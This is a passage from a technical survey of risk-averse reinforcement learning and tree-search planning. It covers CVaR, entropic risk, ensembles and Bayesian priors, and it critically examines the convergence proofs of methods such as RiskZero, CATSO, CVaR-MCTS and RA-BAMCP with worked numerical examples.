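| Reward and later value | True CVaR at 50% | Separate draws | Same level for both draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| same sign | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| unrelated | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| opposite signs | 0 | −1 | −2 |

Sharing the level is safe because superadditivity guarantees that the result never exceeds the true CVaR. But it treats the bad outcomes at every step as if they all occurred together, so over a long path it would make the planner about as conservative as nested CVaR does.

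Separate draws are correct if the state and action determine the next state, and the state contains everything that affects more than one reward. A maze with fixed corridors meets these conditions if each gate's toll is drawn independently. The robot's position after a gate doesn't depend on the toll, so a high toll at one gate gives no information about the toll at the next.

The search can misjudge tail risk even when the robot's movement is predictable. Suppose one day in ten is icy, the robot's sensors don't detect the ice, and on icy days the robot loses 1 point at each of ten steps. It always reaches the intended position, but its rewards share a hidden cause. Its total is −10 on icy days and 0 otherwise, so the CVaR at 10% is −10. The dynamics network takes in the action but not the sampled reward, so the next latent state is the same after a sampled loss of 1 as after no loss. The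 search then draws the following reward as if the day might still be dry.

In this example, searching deeper makes the estimate worse. The value network can learn the correct distribution of all the remaining rewards together, and each further step of search replaces part of that distribution with separate draws:

| Rewards drawn separately | Estimated CVaR at 10% (true value −10) |
|---|---|
| 1 | −9.1 |
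| 5 | −5.5 |
| 10 | −2.85 |

These figures assume perfect networks and a very large $D$. When nobody can see that a road is icy, planning more would hide most of the risk, even though the subtitle of Yassin and Wen's paper begins "Plan More to Risk Less".

### What chance transitions would require

To handle random transitions, the search would have to draw a separate chance outcome from the model for each of the $D$ samples, pass it to the dynamics network, and then draw the reward and the later value given that outcome. Trinh and colleagues define their target in the same order, with the next state drawn first and both the reward and the later value depending on it. In the example with equal signs, a good outcome would then give +1 twice and a bad one −1 twice, so the CVaR would correctly be −2.

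Doing this inside a learned model would take much more computation because the samples would no longer share a single path. With $D = 100$, the search might need up to 100 times as many calls to the dynamics network. It would also have to let the agent act differently after different outcomes, such as turning back when the ice cracks.

Random transitions would also bring back time inconsistency, because reaching a state would rule out the trips that went elsewhere. The past return can't fix this, because it describes only trips that reached the present state.

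Yassin and Wen suggest combining Stochastic MuZero with state augmentation, which means adding a variable such as the remaining target to the state. This raises a problem of its own. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, whose abstract appears on Mila's *Esther Derman* page, warns that state augmentation can lead to degenerate fixed points unless one restricts the permitted value functions. Bäuerle and Ott's average shortfall shows how. If $W(s,t)$ is the smallest achievable average shortfall below a target $t$, and no trajectory ever ends, then

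$$W(s,t) = \gamma\, \min_a E\Big[\,W\Big(s',\, \frac{t-r}{\gamma}\Big)\Big]$$

The function that is zero everywhere satisfies this equation for any rewards. An agent that learned it would predict no shortfall for any target. A learning method has to exclude such solutions, for example by requiring the shortfall to be at least the gap between the target and the best possible return.

### Reported results and open directions

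Yassin and Wen tested RiskZero on tasks designed to check whether an agent can learn risk-averse behaviour from pixels, and on larger combinatorial tasks. *RiskZero* reports that the method consistently outperformed the leading risk-sensitive methods in all settings and learned from less experience. It also reports that the combined samples recovered the correct return distributions. This is the most direct evidence for the sampling step, but it supports the method only for deterministic dynamics, the paper's focus. It doesn't show that separate draws work when rewards share a cause. In early June 2026, the *RiskZero* repository had no releases, and the code was announced for that month.

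Yassin and Wen note that RiskZero is limited to stationary policies, deterministic dynamics and discrete actions. The restriction to discrete actions looks the easiest to lift, because Sampled MuZero, one of the variants in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, handles continuous actions by planning over a sample of them. RiskZero could score each sampled action as it does now, although a sample might contain no safe action.

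The RiskZero paper also mentions RobustZero, in which Li and colleagues address faulty observations. These are a different danger from an unlucky outcome in a situation that the agent has observed correctly. A planner may need protection against both, since a faulty sensor can make a robot compute the tail of the return distribution for the wrong street.

For efficiency, they point to EfficientZero, which predicts a "value prefix", the sum of the rewards along a path, instead of each reward separately. A version that predicted the distribution of this sum could also help with hidden causes. In the icy-day example, it could learn that the ten losses occur together, so the search would no longer sample them separately. It would still miss a cause that affects both the rewards on the path and the value of the leaf.

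## Planning when the model may be wrong

RiskZero computes risk from the probabilities in its learned model, so any error in them carries over into its decisions. More simulation doesn't correct these errors, and even the safety margin in Wasserstein-MCTS shrinks as simulated visits accumulate, even if the simulator is inaccurate. CVaR at level $\alpha$ does cover probabilities that are too low by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$, but that limit applies to the whole trajectory, and a model error repeated at every step can quickly compound past it.

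### The same error at every step

*Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2021) shows the effect in a betting game. A player starts with 10 units of money and bets 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units in each of six rounds. The return is the money left at the end. The player doesn't know the chance of winning, which is the same in every round. Its average under the player's prior is 10/11, but the prior gives some probability to a game that is almost impossible to win.

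A planner could simplify the problem by setting the chance of winning to its average. This gives the right probability for one loss and badly wrong probabilities for a losing streak:

| Losses in a row | Chance of winning fixed at 10/11 | Chance of winning unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 0.00006% | 1.9% |

If the chance of losing is unknown, a first loss is evidence of a bad game and raises the probability of a second loss to 55%. If the chance is instead fixed at its average, a loss doesn't change the probability of losing the next round.

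Rigter and colleagues ran a planner that maximised CVaR at $\alpha = 0.03$ in the averaged model. Over 2,000 test games its CVaR was 0, meaning it lost all its money in the worst 3% of games. It would have kept its initial 10 units by never betting. The planner optimised for the worst outcomes, but the averaged model gave a losing streak almost no probability.

Physical systems have the same problem. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) gives the example of a drone carrying a payload of unknown mass, which makes the errors correlated throughout the flight.

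### Treating the environment as a random draw

Rigter and colleagues' remedy is to include the unknown environment among the things that chance decides:

1. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every environment it considers possible.
2. After each real transition, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. The history of transitions becomes part of the state, because it determines the current beliefs.
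3. The return now reflects both model uncertainty and environment randomness, and the agent maximises the static CVaR of this combined distribution.

An adversary again helps to explain what CVaR protects against. It can multiply the probability of an environment $m$ by $\delta(m)$ and the probability of each transition within it by $\xi_m$, provided that along every trajectory

$$\delta(m)\;\xi_m(s_0,a_0,s_1)\;\xi_m(s_1,a_1,s_2)\cdots \;\le\; \frac{1}{\alpha}$$

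Suppose the delivery robot's model assigns probability 0.9 to an accident rate of 1% on the fast route and probability 0.1 to a rate of 11%. The average is 2%, as before. At $\alpha = 0.05$ the adversary can multiply the probability of an outcome by up to 20 in total. It could raise the probability of the environment with the 11% accident rate from 10% to 50%, a factor of 5, and use the remaining factor of 4 to raise the accident rate there from 11% to 44%.

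To find a policy, Rigter and colleagues turn the problem into a game in which the agent and the adversary take turns. The agent picks an action, and the adversary then reweights the possible next states within the same changing limit as in Chow and colleagues' recursion. The value of this game can be higher than the CVaR of any real policy, contrary to Rigter and colleagues' claim that the best play gives the best possible CVaR. Their proof extends Chow and colleagues' recursion, and Hau and colleagues' counterexample to that recursion also applies here, because a known environment is equivalent to a prior containing only one environment.

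Their tree search, RA-BAMCP, has three kinds of node:

- At the agent's nodes, it selects the action with the highest average result plus a UCT bonus.
- At the adversary's nodes, it selects the reweighting with the lowest average result minus a bonus.
- At chance nodes, it computes the current beliefs and draws the next state from the reweighted probabilities.

The backup uses ordinary averages because the adversary's moves already account for risk. The adversary can choose from infinitely many reweightings, so the search starts with one and adds more as visits accumulate, reaching about ten at a node with 100,000 visits. To propose a new one, the search fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the results of untried options and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The search then picks the reweighting that could plausibly be worst for the agent.

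Rigter and colleagues tested RA-BAMCP on the betting game and on a navigation task in which a car doesn't know how fast traffic moves on four types of road. The table shows the CVaR of each planner at the level it was set to optimise:

| Planner | Betting, α = 0.03 | Betting, α = 0.2 | Navigation, α = 0.03 | Navigation, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 20.09 | 23.51 | 27.76 |
| CVaR in the averaged model | 0.00 | 19.33 | 20.65 | 20.42 |
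| Policy gradient for CVaR | 2.90 | 19.85 | 23.92 | 24.70 |
| Bayesian search for the best average | 0.00 | 17.07 | 5.56 | 21.46 |

These are returns from actual play, so they don't depend on the disputed proof. RA-BAMCP clearly beat planning in the averaged model in three of the four columns. In the betting game at $\alpha = 0.2$, the standard errors are about 1 and the first three planners are too close to separate. Caution greatly reduced the average return. At $\alpha = 0.03$, RA-BAMCP ended the betting game with an average of 10, so it hardly bet at all, while the search that maximized the average return ended with 59.

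Every test environment came from the same prior that the planner used, so the tests don't show what happens when the prior is wrong. RA-BAMCP is also slow. It needed over four minutes of computation per navigation episode at $\alpha = 0.03$, and it has to compute beliefs at every new chance node, which rules out complicated priors. Rigter and colleagues suggest guiding the search with a neural network, as AlphaGo does.

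### One risk measure across an ensemble

An ensemble, a set of networks trained separately on the same task, is a common substitute for a prior in large problems. The networks should agree where the data settle the answer and differ where data are missing. *One Risk to Rule Them All* (Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes, 2022) uses an ensemble to learn from a fixed dataset, when the agent can't try anything out. An ordinary planner here tends to pick actions that are missing from the data and that the model wrongly predicts to be excellent.

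Their algorithm, 1R2R, trains a policy on imagined transitions:

1. Fit an ensemble to the data. Each network outputs a normal distribution over the next state and reward.
2. Start from a recorded state, take the policy's action, and draw several candidate next states from the ensemble.
3. Rank the candidates with the value network and, for CVaR, continue from one of the worst. With ten candidates and $\alpha = 0.2$, this is one of the lowest two.
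4. After a few such steps, update the policy and the value network by a standard method, on a mixture of real and imagined transitions.

Unlucky draws and disagreement between networks both produce bad candidates, so the policy learns to avoid both. In a simplified case, let $\sigma_A$ be the standard deviation from environment randomness and $\sigma_E$ the standard deviation between the networks' predictions, both measured in units of value. CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ is then

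$$\text{mean} - 1.755\,\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_E^2}$$

With $\sigma_A = 3$ and $\sigma_E = 4$, the deduction is 8.8, and swapping the two numbers changes nothing.

1R2R draws a new sample from the combined ensemble at every step, so it would treat the losses in the betting game as independent. Its nested CVaR objective compensates for this. With $\alpha = 0.03$ and a 9% chance of losing, the worst 3% of outcomes in every round are all losses, so the agent would refuse to bet.

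Rigter and colleagues removed the risk measure and the ensemble in turn. One task was to exchange 100 units of currency before a deadline, and another was to choose drug doses for simulated HIV patients:

| Method | Currency, CVaR at 10% | Currency, average | HIV, CVaR at 10% | HIV, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | 64.0 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.5 |
| 1R2R without the risk measure | 31.4 | 99.7 | 41.2 | 56.7 |
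| 1R2R with a single network | 61.3 | 80.1 | 47.3 | 64.3 |
| CODAC (learns return distributions, no model) | 67.6 | 74.0 | 26.7 | 59.9 |
| RAMBO (pessimistic model, risk-neutral) | 28.7 | 99.6 | 52.5 | 73.3 |

On the currency task, nearly all the benefit came from the risk measure. The ensemble added 2.7 points, about as much as results varied between training runs. It mattered more for stability, because training with a single network failed on some robot datasets. On one dataset from a simulated walking robot under strong random pushes, 1R2R did much worse than TD3+BC, a simple risk-neutral method that imitates the data. Its CVaR was 10.8, compared with 60.2 for TD3+BC. Rigter and colleagues tuned the risk level and the length of imagined trajectories by testing policies in the environment, which a designer with only a fixed dataset could not do.

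### Avoiding chance but seeking out ignorance

When the agent can still gather data, penalising both kinds of uncertainty has a drawback: the agent stays away from the places where it has most to learn. Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Uncertainty*, therefore give the two opposite signs. Their planner, RAZER, samples whole sequences of actions, simulates them with an ensemble of five networks, keeps the best ones, and samples new sequences near those. After a few rounds it executes the first action and plans again. The best sequence is the one with the lowest

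$$\text{cost} + w_A \sum_k \sqrt{\text{Var}^A_k} - w_E \sum_k \sqrt{\text{Var}^E_k} + \text{safety penalty}$$

$\text{Var}^A_k$ estimates the environment's randomness at step $k$ by averaging the variances that the networks predict. $\text{Var}^E_k$ measures how much the networks' predictions for that step differ. The safety penalty applies when the estimated probability of entering a forbidden region exceeds a chosen limit. The penalty covers both kinds of uncertainty because a collision does the same damage whatever caused the misjudgement.

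In one test, the agent had to cross lava by one of three bridges. The shortest had random gusts of wind, another had no walls, and the longest had walls. PETS, an earlier planner that minimises the average cost over the ensemble, learned one route and explored little else. With the bonus for ensemble disagreement, RAZER explored much more of the map. When Vlastelica and colleagues then gave both planners the same well-trained model, PETS succeeded in 58% of runs and RAZER in up to 96%, depending on the weight $w_A$. When they set that weight too high, the agent barely moved.

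They conclude that separating the two uncertainties is essential. They argue soundly that a bonus for total uncertainty would keep drawing the agent to the windy bridge, because no amount of data makes the gusts predictable. But the experiments vary only the two weights and include no planner with a single penalty or bonus for total uncertainty. They show that each term helps, but they don't test whether separating the uncertainties works better than merging them. Two of the four tasks also used noisy copies of the true simulator instead of learned networks, so those tasks had no model error to handle.

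RAZER's penalty is also cruder than CVaR because it grows with the spread of future states, whether the outcomes are good, bad or irrelevant to the task.

### Setting two levels of caution

Han, He and Liu (2025), in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, keep the two uncertainties apart but guard against both. An inner risk measure $\rho_m$ handles chance within each possible environment $m$, and an outer one, $\beta$, handles the uncertainty about which environment is real. They work with costs. For returns, the Bellman equation becomes

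$$V(s) = \max_a\; \beta_m\Big[\rho_m\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big)\Big]$$

For the robot that is unsure whether the accident rate is 1% or 11%, the inner CVaR at 5% is −4 in the first case and −60 in the second. The outer measure then decides how much the second case counts:

| Rule | Score of the fast route |
|---|---|
| One CVaR at 5% over everything | −18 |
| Inner CVaR at 5%, outer average | −9.6 |
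| Inner CVaR at 5%, outer CVaR at 50% | −15.2 |
| Inner CVaR at 5%, outer CVaR at 10% | −60 |

Two layers are thus not automatically more cautious than one. Their advantage is that a designer can plan for, say, the worst 5% of trips under the worse half of their beliefs about the model, and choose each number for its own reason.

The algorithm alternates between acting and planning. It collects transitions, updates its distribution over possible environments, and samples many environments from it. It then computes the inner risk in each one and applies the outer measure across them, repeating these two steps until the values converge. As data accumulate, the sampled environments become alike and the outer measure stops affecting the values.

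Han and colleagues also bound the error in the values by the remaining uncertainty about the transition probabilities. The bound is loose for CVaR. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 0.05$ and costs between −1 and 1, it is 4,000 times the summed error in the probabilities. Values can differ by at most 20, so the bound is informative only when that error is below 0.005. The method covers finite sets of states and actions. Because it applies both measures at every step, it shares the drawbacks of nested risk over long horizons.

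### When the whole ensemble is wrong together

1R2R and RAZER both depend on disagreement to reveal ignorance. But the networks in an ensemble usually have the same data, design and training objective, so they can all make the same mistake. If the prediction errors of any two networks have a correlation $c$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected variance between the networks is only

$$\sigma^2(1 - c)$$

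With $\sigma = 4$ and $c = 0.9$, the visible disagreement is about 1.3, and adding more networks doesn't change it. In the earlier example with $\sigma_A = 3$, the deduction for risk falls from 8.8 to 5.7.

Networks that share a design can agree on a wrong answer even with unlimited data. Every network in 1R2R and RAZER outputs a normal distribution. If these networks were fitted to the return of the fast route, they would all converge to a mean of 8.6 and a standard deviation of 9.8. The CVaR at 1% of that distribution is −17.5, but the route's true CVaR is −60.

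A similar failure occurs when an accident is missing from the training data the networks share, because they all learn that it doesn't happen. Vlastelica and colleagues warn that an agent may enter unsafe regions where it underestimates the uncertainty. Their exploration bonus can't correct this, because it rewards the agent only for visiting places where the networks disagree.

Ensembles are still useful despite this objection. In a one-step example from *One Risk to Rule Them All*, disagreement grew enough outside the range of the data to stop the agent from choosing an action that the average prediction wrongly favoured. Ensembles are better at flagging unfamiliar actions than rare outcomes of familiar ones. A Bayesian prior can have blind spots too, but they are easier to inspect because the designer can look up the probability it assigns to an accident.

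### Driving dangerously in a simulator

Another defence is to train the model on the kinds of events missing from its data. Sun, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware World Model Predictive Control for Generalizable End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, address the problem that recordings of good drivers contain almost no crashes. In the optional first stage of their training, which uses such recordings, the part of the network that predicts collisions is trained only on the label "none".

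The next stage, in a simulator, corrects this. The system, RaWMPC, samples 50 action sequences and ranks them by predicted cost. It usually carries out one of those with the lowest predicted cost, but by the end of training, 30% of the time it deliberately picks one of the five most dangerous. Unlike repeating recorded accidents in the training data, choosing dangerous actions doesn't distort the probability of a crash given the situation and the action. The crash frequencies still come from the simulator, though, not from real roads.

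When driving, RaWMPC compares ten action sequences over ten steps and takes the one with the lowest

$$\sum_{k=1}^{10} \eta_k\Big(-\text{progress}_k + \sum_j \lambda_j\, P_k(\text{event } j)\Big)$$

The weight $\lambda_j$ is 10 for leaving the lane, 15 for ignoring a sign and 30 for a collision, and $\eta_k$ falls from 1 to 1/8 for later steps. This is an average with heavy penalties, although it is called "risk-aware", so a 2% chance of a collision is penalized as much as a 6% chance of leaving the lane. The method uses no tail measure or ensemble.

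On Bench2Drive, a simulated test with 220 short routes, RaWMPC completed 70.5% of routes, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier method, a difference of about three routes. In the more relevant test, each system trained only in sunshine and then drove in rain. RaWMPC's driving score was 41.4, down from 53.7 when its training had included rain. The score of SimLingo, the strongest competitor, fell further, from 51.7 to 33.5. However, RaWMPC completed only 11% of the rainy routes.

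Errors in predicting danger can also cancel most of the benefit of planning to avoid it. *Driving on Registers, Reasoning on Risk* (2026) gives a driving planner a map of the risks around the car. The planner scored 0.9367 without the map, 0.9506 with a perfect map, and 0.9400 with a map predicted from sensors, so the predicted map provided about a quarter of the perfect map's gain.

### Corrupted observations

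All these methods assume that the agent observes its situation correctly. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a collection of test tasks, treats disturbed observations, actions, rewards and dynamics as separate problems. RobustZero, by Li and colleagues, addresses disturbed observations in MuZero-type planners. It trains the representation network to produce nearly the same starting latent state from a clean observation and a disturbed one, so that the search reaches the same decision from either.

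A robot that is robust to sensor noise still needs tail-risk planning. If its search is risk-neutral, it takes the fast route every time, even when it observes everything correctly.

The two aims can conflict. A representation that is insensitive to small changes in the image may also lose the faint sheen that distinguishes ice from wet asphalt. A designer who combines RobustZero's training with a risk-averse search would have to check that the latent state still separates situations with similar average returns but different worst outcomes.

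## What the convergence proofs establish

A convergence proof shows that an algorithm's answer approaches a specific target as the algorithm runs more simulations or updates. For risk-averse planners, most of these proofs assume a correct model, so they don't cover the model errors just described. They also have different targets. For example, one search converges to the best nested CVaR and another to the best entropic risk, and neither result guarantees the best static CVaR.

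Two learning methods are useful for comparison. Wang, Liang and colleagues turn several static risk measures into ordinary averages by giving the agent a memory (*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*). Su, Hau and colleagues learn entropic risk with Q-learning, a standard method that adjusts an action's estimated value after every observed transition (*Risk-Averse Total-Reward Reinforcement Learning*). In the table, $n$ is the number of simulations.

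| Method | Objective | Policies | Main assumptions | What the proof gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiskZero | static coherent risk | stationary | deterministic transitions; every history has positive probability | values approach the optimum, with no rate | network errors, finite samples, chance transitions |
| CATSO and PATSO | nested CVaR | state and depth | finite depth, bounded rewards, finitely many next states, unique best action | expected error of the root value of order $n^{-1/2}$ | a rate for the recommended action |
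| CVaR-MCTS | average reward, with a limit on the static CVaR of cost | state and remaining budget | observed CVaR already within the limit | true CVaR close to the limit after enough visits; a regret bound | whether the search finds a safe policy |
| Wasserstein-MCTS | as for CVaR-MCTS | state and remaining budget | observed CVaR plus a margin within the limit | a lower bound on the probability of safety | as for CVaR-MCTS |
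| Entropic tree search | static entropic risk | state and time | finite horizon, bounded costs, unique best action | root value converges, at best at rate $n^{-1/2}$ | usable constants |
| Reduction to averages | static CVaR, entropic risk, mean-variance | history | an algorithm that solves the enlarged risk-neutral task | that algorithm's guarantee carries over | the difficulty of the enlarged task |
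| Entropic Q-learning | entropic risk and EVaR of total reward | stationary | no discounting | convergence to the best stationary policy | tree search |

### RiskZero: exact scores and deterministic transitions

Yassin and Wen support their convergence claim in *RiskZero* with two results. They call the permitted policies "history-stationary", meaning that the history of observations and actions serves as the current state.

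Theorem 3.1 concerns a softmax policy, in which an action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its logit. Suppose each round adds a positive multiple $c$ of the action's risk score $q$ to its logit, in the manner of Gumbel MuZero. The new policy is then

$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid h) \;\propto\; \pi_t(a \mid h)\, e^{\,c\,q_t(h,a)}$$

If every history $h$ has positive probability, the risk value of every history converges to the best achievable one.

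If a risky action has a score of −8, one with a certain outcome has a score of 4, and $c = 0.1$, each round multiplies the odds in favour of the certain action by $e^{1.2}$, or about 3.3. Even a policy that starts by choosing the risky action 99% of the time chooses the certain one more than 99.9% of the time after ten rounds. But an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, which is why the theorem requires positive starting probabilities.

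In practice, a positive probability can be too small to matter. Four actions over 20 steps give about a trillion action sequences, so a training run will miss nearly all of them. A network has to generalise from the sequences it was trained on, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it generalises.

The theorem also gives no convergence rate and doesn't account for inaccurate scores. With ten samples per simulation, RiskZero's average score for the fast route is −2.8, although the route's true CVaR at 5% is −18. If the alternative is a certain −10, the update above would converge to the fast route. In *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Prasad (2026) observes that people increasingly take learned return distributions at face value, including for safety monitoring, although nobody had directly measured whether trained agents' risk claims hold.

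The search computes the "expected risk", which is the average of the paths' risk scores. The "true risk" is the risk of the policy's whole return distribution. In Proposition 3.3, Yassin and Wen prove that, for any coherent risk measure, a deterministic policy is optimal for one exactly when it is optimal for the other.

When transitions are deterministic, a deterministic policy follows a single path, so its expected risk and true risk are equal. For CVaR, choosing among paths at random can't beat the best single path. In the maximisation form of CVaR, a mixture's score at any fixed target is the average of the paths' scores at that target, and no path scores above its own CVaR. The mixture's CVaR is therefore at most the average of the paths' CVaRs, which can't exceed the highest of them.

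Chance transitions break this equivalence. Suppose the next state shows whether the fast route ended in a delivery or an accident. The search then has one path that returns 10 and another that returns −60. Averaging their scores gives 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 60 = 8.6 at every $\alpha$, which is the plain mean. The search would prefer the fast route to a certain 8, as a risk-neutral search would. Extending the search to chance transitions therefore requires a different backup as well as a different model.

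### CATSO and PATSO: from one choice to a whole tree

Trinh and colleagues prove that after $n$ simulations the root value $\hat V_n$ satisfies

$$E\big[\,|\hat V_n - V|\,\big] \le \frac{C'}{\sqrt n}$$

where $V$ is the best nested CVaR and $C'$ is an unspecified constant. Four times as many simulations halve the bound, but without $C'$ a user can't tell how many simulations are enough. CATSO adds an error proportional to the spacing of its bins divided by $\alpha$. PATSO adds a similar term if it merges particles to save memory.

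The proof starts with a single choice. The returns of each action drift over time because the search below it is still improving. At any moment, the error has two sources: the estimated CVaR of each action may be wrong, and the search has spent some visits on worse actions, which count in the state's value. The exploration bonus, $C n^{1/4}/N_a^{1/2}$ for an action with $N_a$ visits, limits those visits. It falls below the gap $\Delta$ between the action and the best one when

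$$N_a > \frac{C^2\sqrt n}{\Delta^2}$$

With $C = 1$ and $\Delta = 0.5$, this takes about 400 of 10,000 visits and 4,000 of a million, so the share of wasted visits falls from 4% to 0.4%.

This argument needs a gap between the best action and the next best, so it assumes a unique best action. Trinh and colleagues note that exact ties can be handled by treating all tied actions as best. A near tie makes the constant very large, even though choosing an almost equally good action does little harm.

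The next step shows that, one level up the tree, the distribution of an action's stored samples approaches the correct one as the estimates for the next states converge. If the sample distribution is a Wasserstein distance $w$ from the correct one, their CVaRs differ by at most $w/\alpha$, so at $\alpha = 0.05$ a distance of 0.01 can change the CVaR by as much as 0.2. This step assumes finitely many possible next states. The rarest of them gets the fewest visits, so its estimate converges last.

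Finally, Trinh and colleagues repeat the argument from the bottom of the tree to the root. A fixed policy takes over at the bottom, and the target includes the CVaR of its returns. If the tree is five steps deep and the danger lies at step six, the search converges to the best plan that hands control to the fixed policy after step five. A better policy for the later steps could make a different first action preferable.

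The bound covers the value estimate at the root rather than the action the agent takes. Trinh and colleagues call it a bound on "simple regret", which usually means how much worse the recommended action is than the best one, but they define it as the shortfall of the value estimate. The proof implies that every action's score eventually becomes accurate, so the recommendation should eventually be right too, though this may take much longer. If a worse action gets only about $\sqrt n$ visits, the error in its score shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, that error is 0.1 after 10,000 simulations, compared with 0.01 for the root value.

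The theorem also does not cover the version of CATSO used in the experiments, which widens the range of its bins. Trinh and colleagues describe the widening as a heuristic outside the proof.

The factor $1/\alpha$ overstates the CVaR error from CATSO's bins. Rounding moves each sample by at most half a bin, so by monotonicity and translation invariance it changes the CVaR at that step by at most half a bin, whatever $\alpha$ is. PATSO's merging, however, can change the CVaR by many times the Wasserstein distance, as the factor allows. If the merged particles at −60 and −50 from the earlier example each have a probability of 0.02, the Wasserstein distance is 0.2, but the CVaR at 2% rises by 5.

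### CVaR-MCTS: what 590,000 visits guarantee

Zhang and colleagues give an explicit number of visits for their safety guarantee. With $K$ limits on cost, a permitted failure probability $\delta$ and a permitted error $\varepsilon$, each node in the tree needs

$$N \ge \frac{4}{\alpha^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For one limit, a 5% tail, 95% confidence and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 1,600 × 3.69 / 0.01, or about 590,000 visits. A 1% tail raises this to 14.8 million visits. The grid experiment used a 10% tail and 2,000 episodes. Even if every episode had visited the same node, the formula would allow an error of up to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1.

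The theorem assumes that the observed CVaR meets the limit, and shows that the true CVaR then exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$, with high probability. This result bounds sampling error and would apply to costs recorded from any fixed policy. It doesn't show that CVaR-MCTS finds a policy that meets the limit.

The proof has three further problems:

- It sets the number of samples $N$ equal to the planning horizon $H$. Taken literally, the bound then requires a trajectory of 590,000 steps, while the traffic tests used 20.
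- It treats the cost as an average per step, between 0 and 1, although the theorem concerns the total. Over 20 steps, an error of 0.1 in the average is an error of 2 in the total, half of the permitted total of 4.
- It applies Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, to the excess cost above one fixed threshold. CVaR requires the limit to hold at all thresholds together.

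The problem with the thresholds is easy to repair. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits the error of a whole observed distribution at once. For independent trips under a fixed policy, it gives

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}$$

or about 74,000 trips in the same example. So 590,000 independent samples would be more than enough. But a tree search doesn't produce such samples, because its policy changes as it learns. Trinh and colleagues deal with this drift explicitly, while the safety proof for CVaR-MCTS ignores it.

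Zhang and colleagues also bound the regret, the total shortfall in reward compared with the best policy that respects the cost limit. Their bound grows like $\sqrt{n \ln n}$ over $n$ simulations, so the average shortfall per simulation tends to zero. Low regret doesn't imply safety, because a policy can earn more by breaking the limit. In the earlier example with a cost budget of 0.1, the fast route earns 9.8 on average, the safe route 8, and the best permitted mixture 8.45. A robot that always takes the fast route has a regret of −1.35 per trip, but its CVaR of cost is four times the limit.

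The regret proof is also inconsistent with the limit. It defines the best action at a node as the one with the highest average return, which here is the fast route, and concludes that the search takes any other action only about $\ln n$ times. But to respect the limit, the search has to take the safe route three quarters of the time. The mistake in the proof is that it drops the difference between the CVaRs of two actions, which is 0.4 in this example. The regret bound might still hold, but it needs another proof.

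For Wasserstein-MCTS, the guaranteed probability of safety is

$$1 - \frac{2}{n^2} - 2e^{-2\varepsilon_0^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ sets the size of the safety margin. At $\varepsilon_0 = 0.1$ the last term is 1.96, so the guaranteed probability is below zero and the theorem says nothing. A 95% guarantee needs $\varepsilon_0$ of about 1.36. At a 5% tail, the margin $\varepsilon_0/(\alpha\sqrt N)$ then takes about 74,000 visits to shrink to 0.1, the same number as in the repaired bound for CVaR-MCTS. The margin therefore doesn't avoid the need for samples. It makes the search cautious until it has them.

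### Entropic risk: a static target without memory

Santos and colleagues prove that their search converges to the best static entropic risk over a fixed number of steps. Optimizing entropic risk does not require tracking past rewards, so the search can ignore them without making the result worse.

Their proof also works upwards from a single choice, but it needs an extra step. In ordinary search, the visit-weighted average of the actions' means equals the mean of all simulated returns. Entropic risk is nonlinear, so the average of the actions' scores differs from the score of all returns pooled. Santos and colleagues show that these two quantities converge to the same value, at best at the rate $n^{-1/2}$, and that the probability of a large error falls as a power of the error's size.

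The weak point of the error bound is its constant, which for a single choice grows like $e^{2\beta R}$ if all costs lie between $-R$ and $R$. With $R = 60$, this factor is 3.3 at $\beta = 0.01$ and about 163,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. At the larger $\beta$, the factor divided by $\sqrt n$ falls below 1 only after about 26 billion simulations. The true error may be far smaller, and the search by Santos and colleagues did well with 1,000 simulations on a four-state problem. The proof also shows only that suitable constants for the exploration bonus exist, and the experiments used the conventional $\sqrt 2$.

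Q-learning removes the need for a simulator. Earlier methods for the entropic risk of the total reward required the transition probabilities, whereas the algorithm of Su and colleagues learns from observed transitions. This is possible because the entropic risk $q$ of a return $X$ is the number that satisfies $E[e^{-\beta(X-q)}] = 1$. An agent can find it by repeating the update

$$q \leftarrow q + \frac{\eta}{\beta}\Big(1 - e^{-\beta(x - q)}\Big)$$

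where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $x$ is the reward plus the current estimate for the next state. On the fast route with $\beta = 0.1$, the correct value is −21.3. There, a delivery moves the estimate up by $9.6\,\eta$ and an accident moves it down by $469\,\eta$. Deliveries are 49 times as common, so the movements cancel on average. Large jumps after rare accidents mean that the learning rate has to be small.

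Discounting normally makes the Bellman update a contraction, meaning that each application shrinks the distance between any two value estimates by at least a fixed factor, so repeated updates converge. Without discounting, they may not converge. *Efficient Algorithms for Mitigating Uncertainty and Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the exponential form of the entropic update to be a contraction without discounting.

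Take again the process that costs 1 point per step and stops with probability 0.1 after each step. If $w = E[e^{-\beta G}]$, then

$$w = e^{\beta}(0.1 + 0.9\,w)$$

Each update multiplies an error in $w$ by $0.9\,e^\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$ this factor is 0.946, so the error shrinks. Above $\beta = 0.105$ the factor exceeds 1 and the error grows. The entropic risk is minus infinity in that range, so no algorithm could avoid the failure.

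### Guarantees for policies with memory

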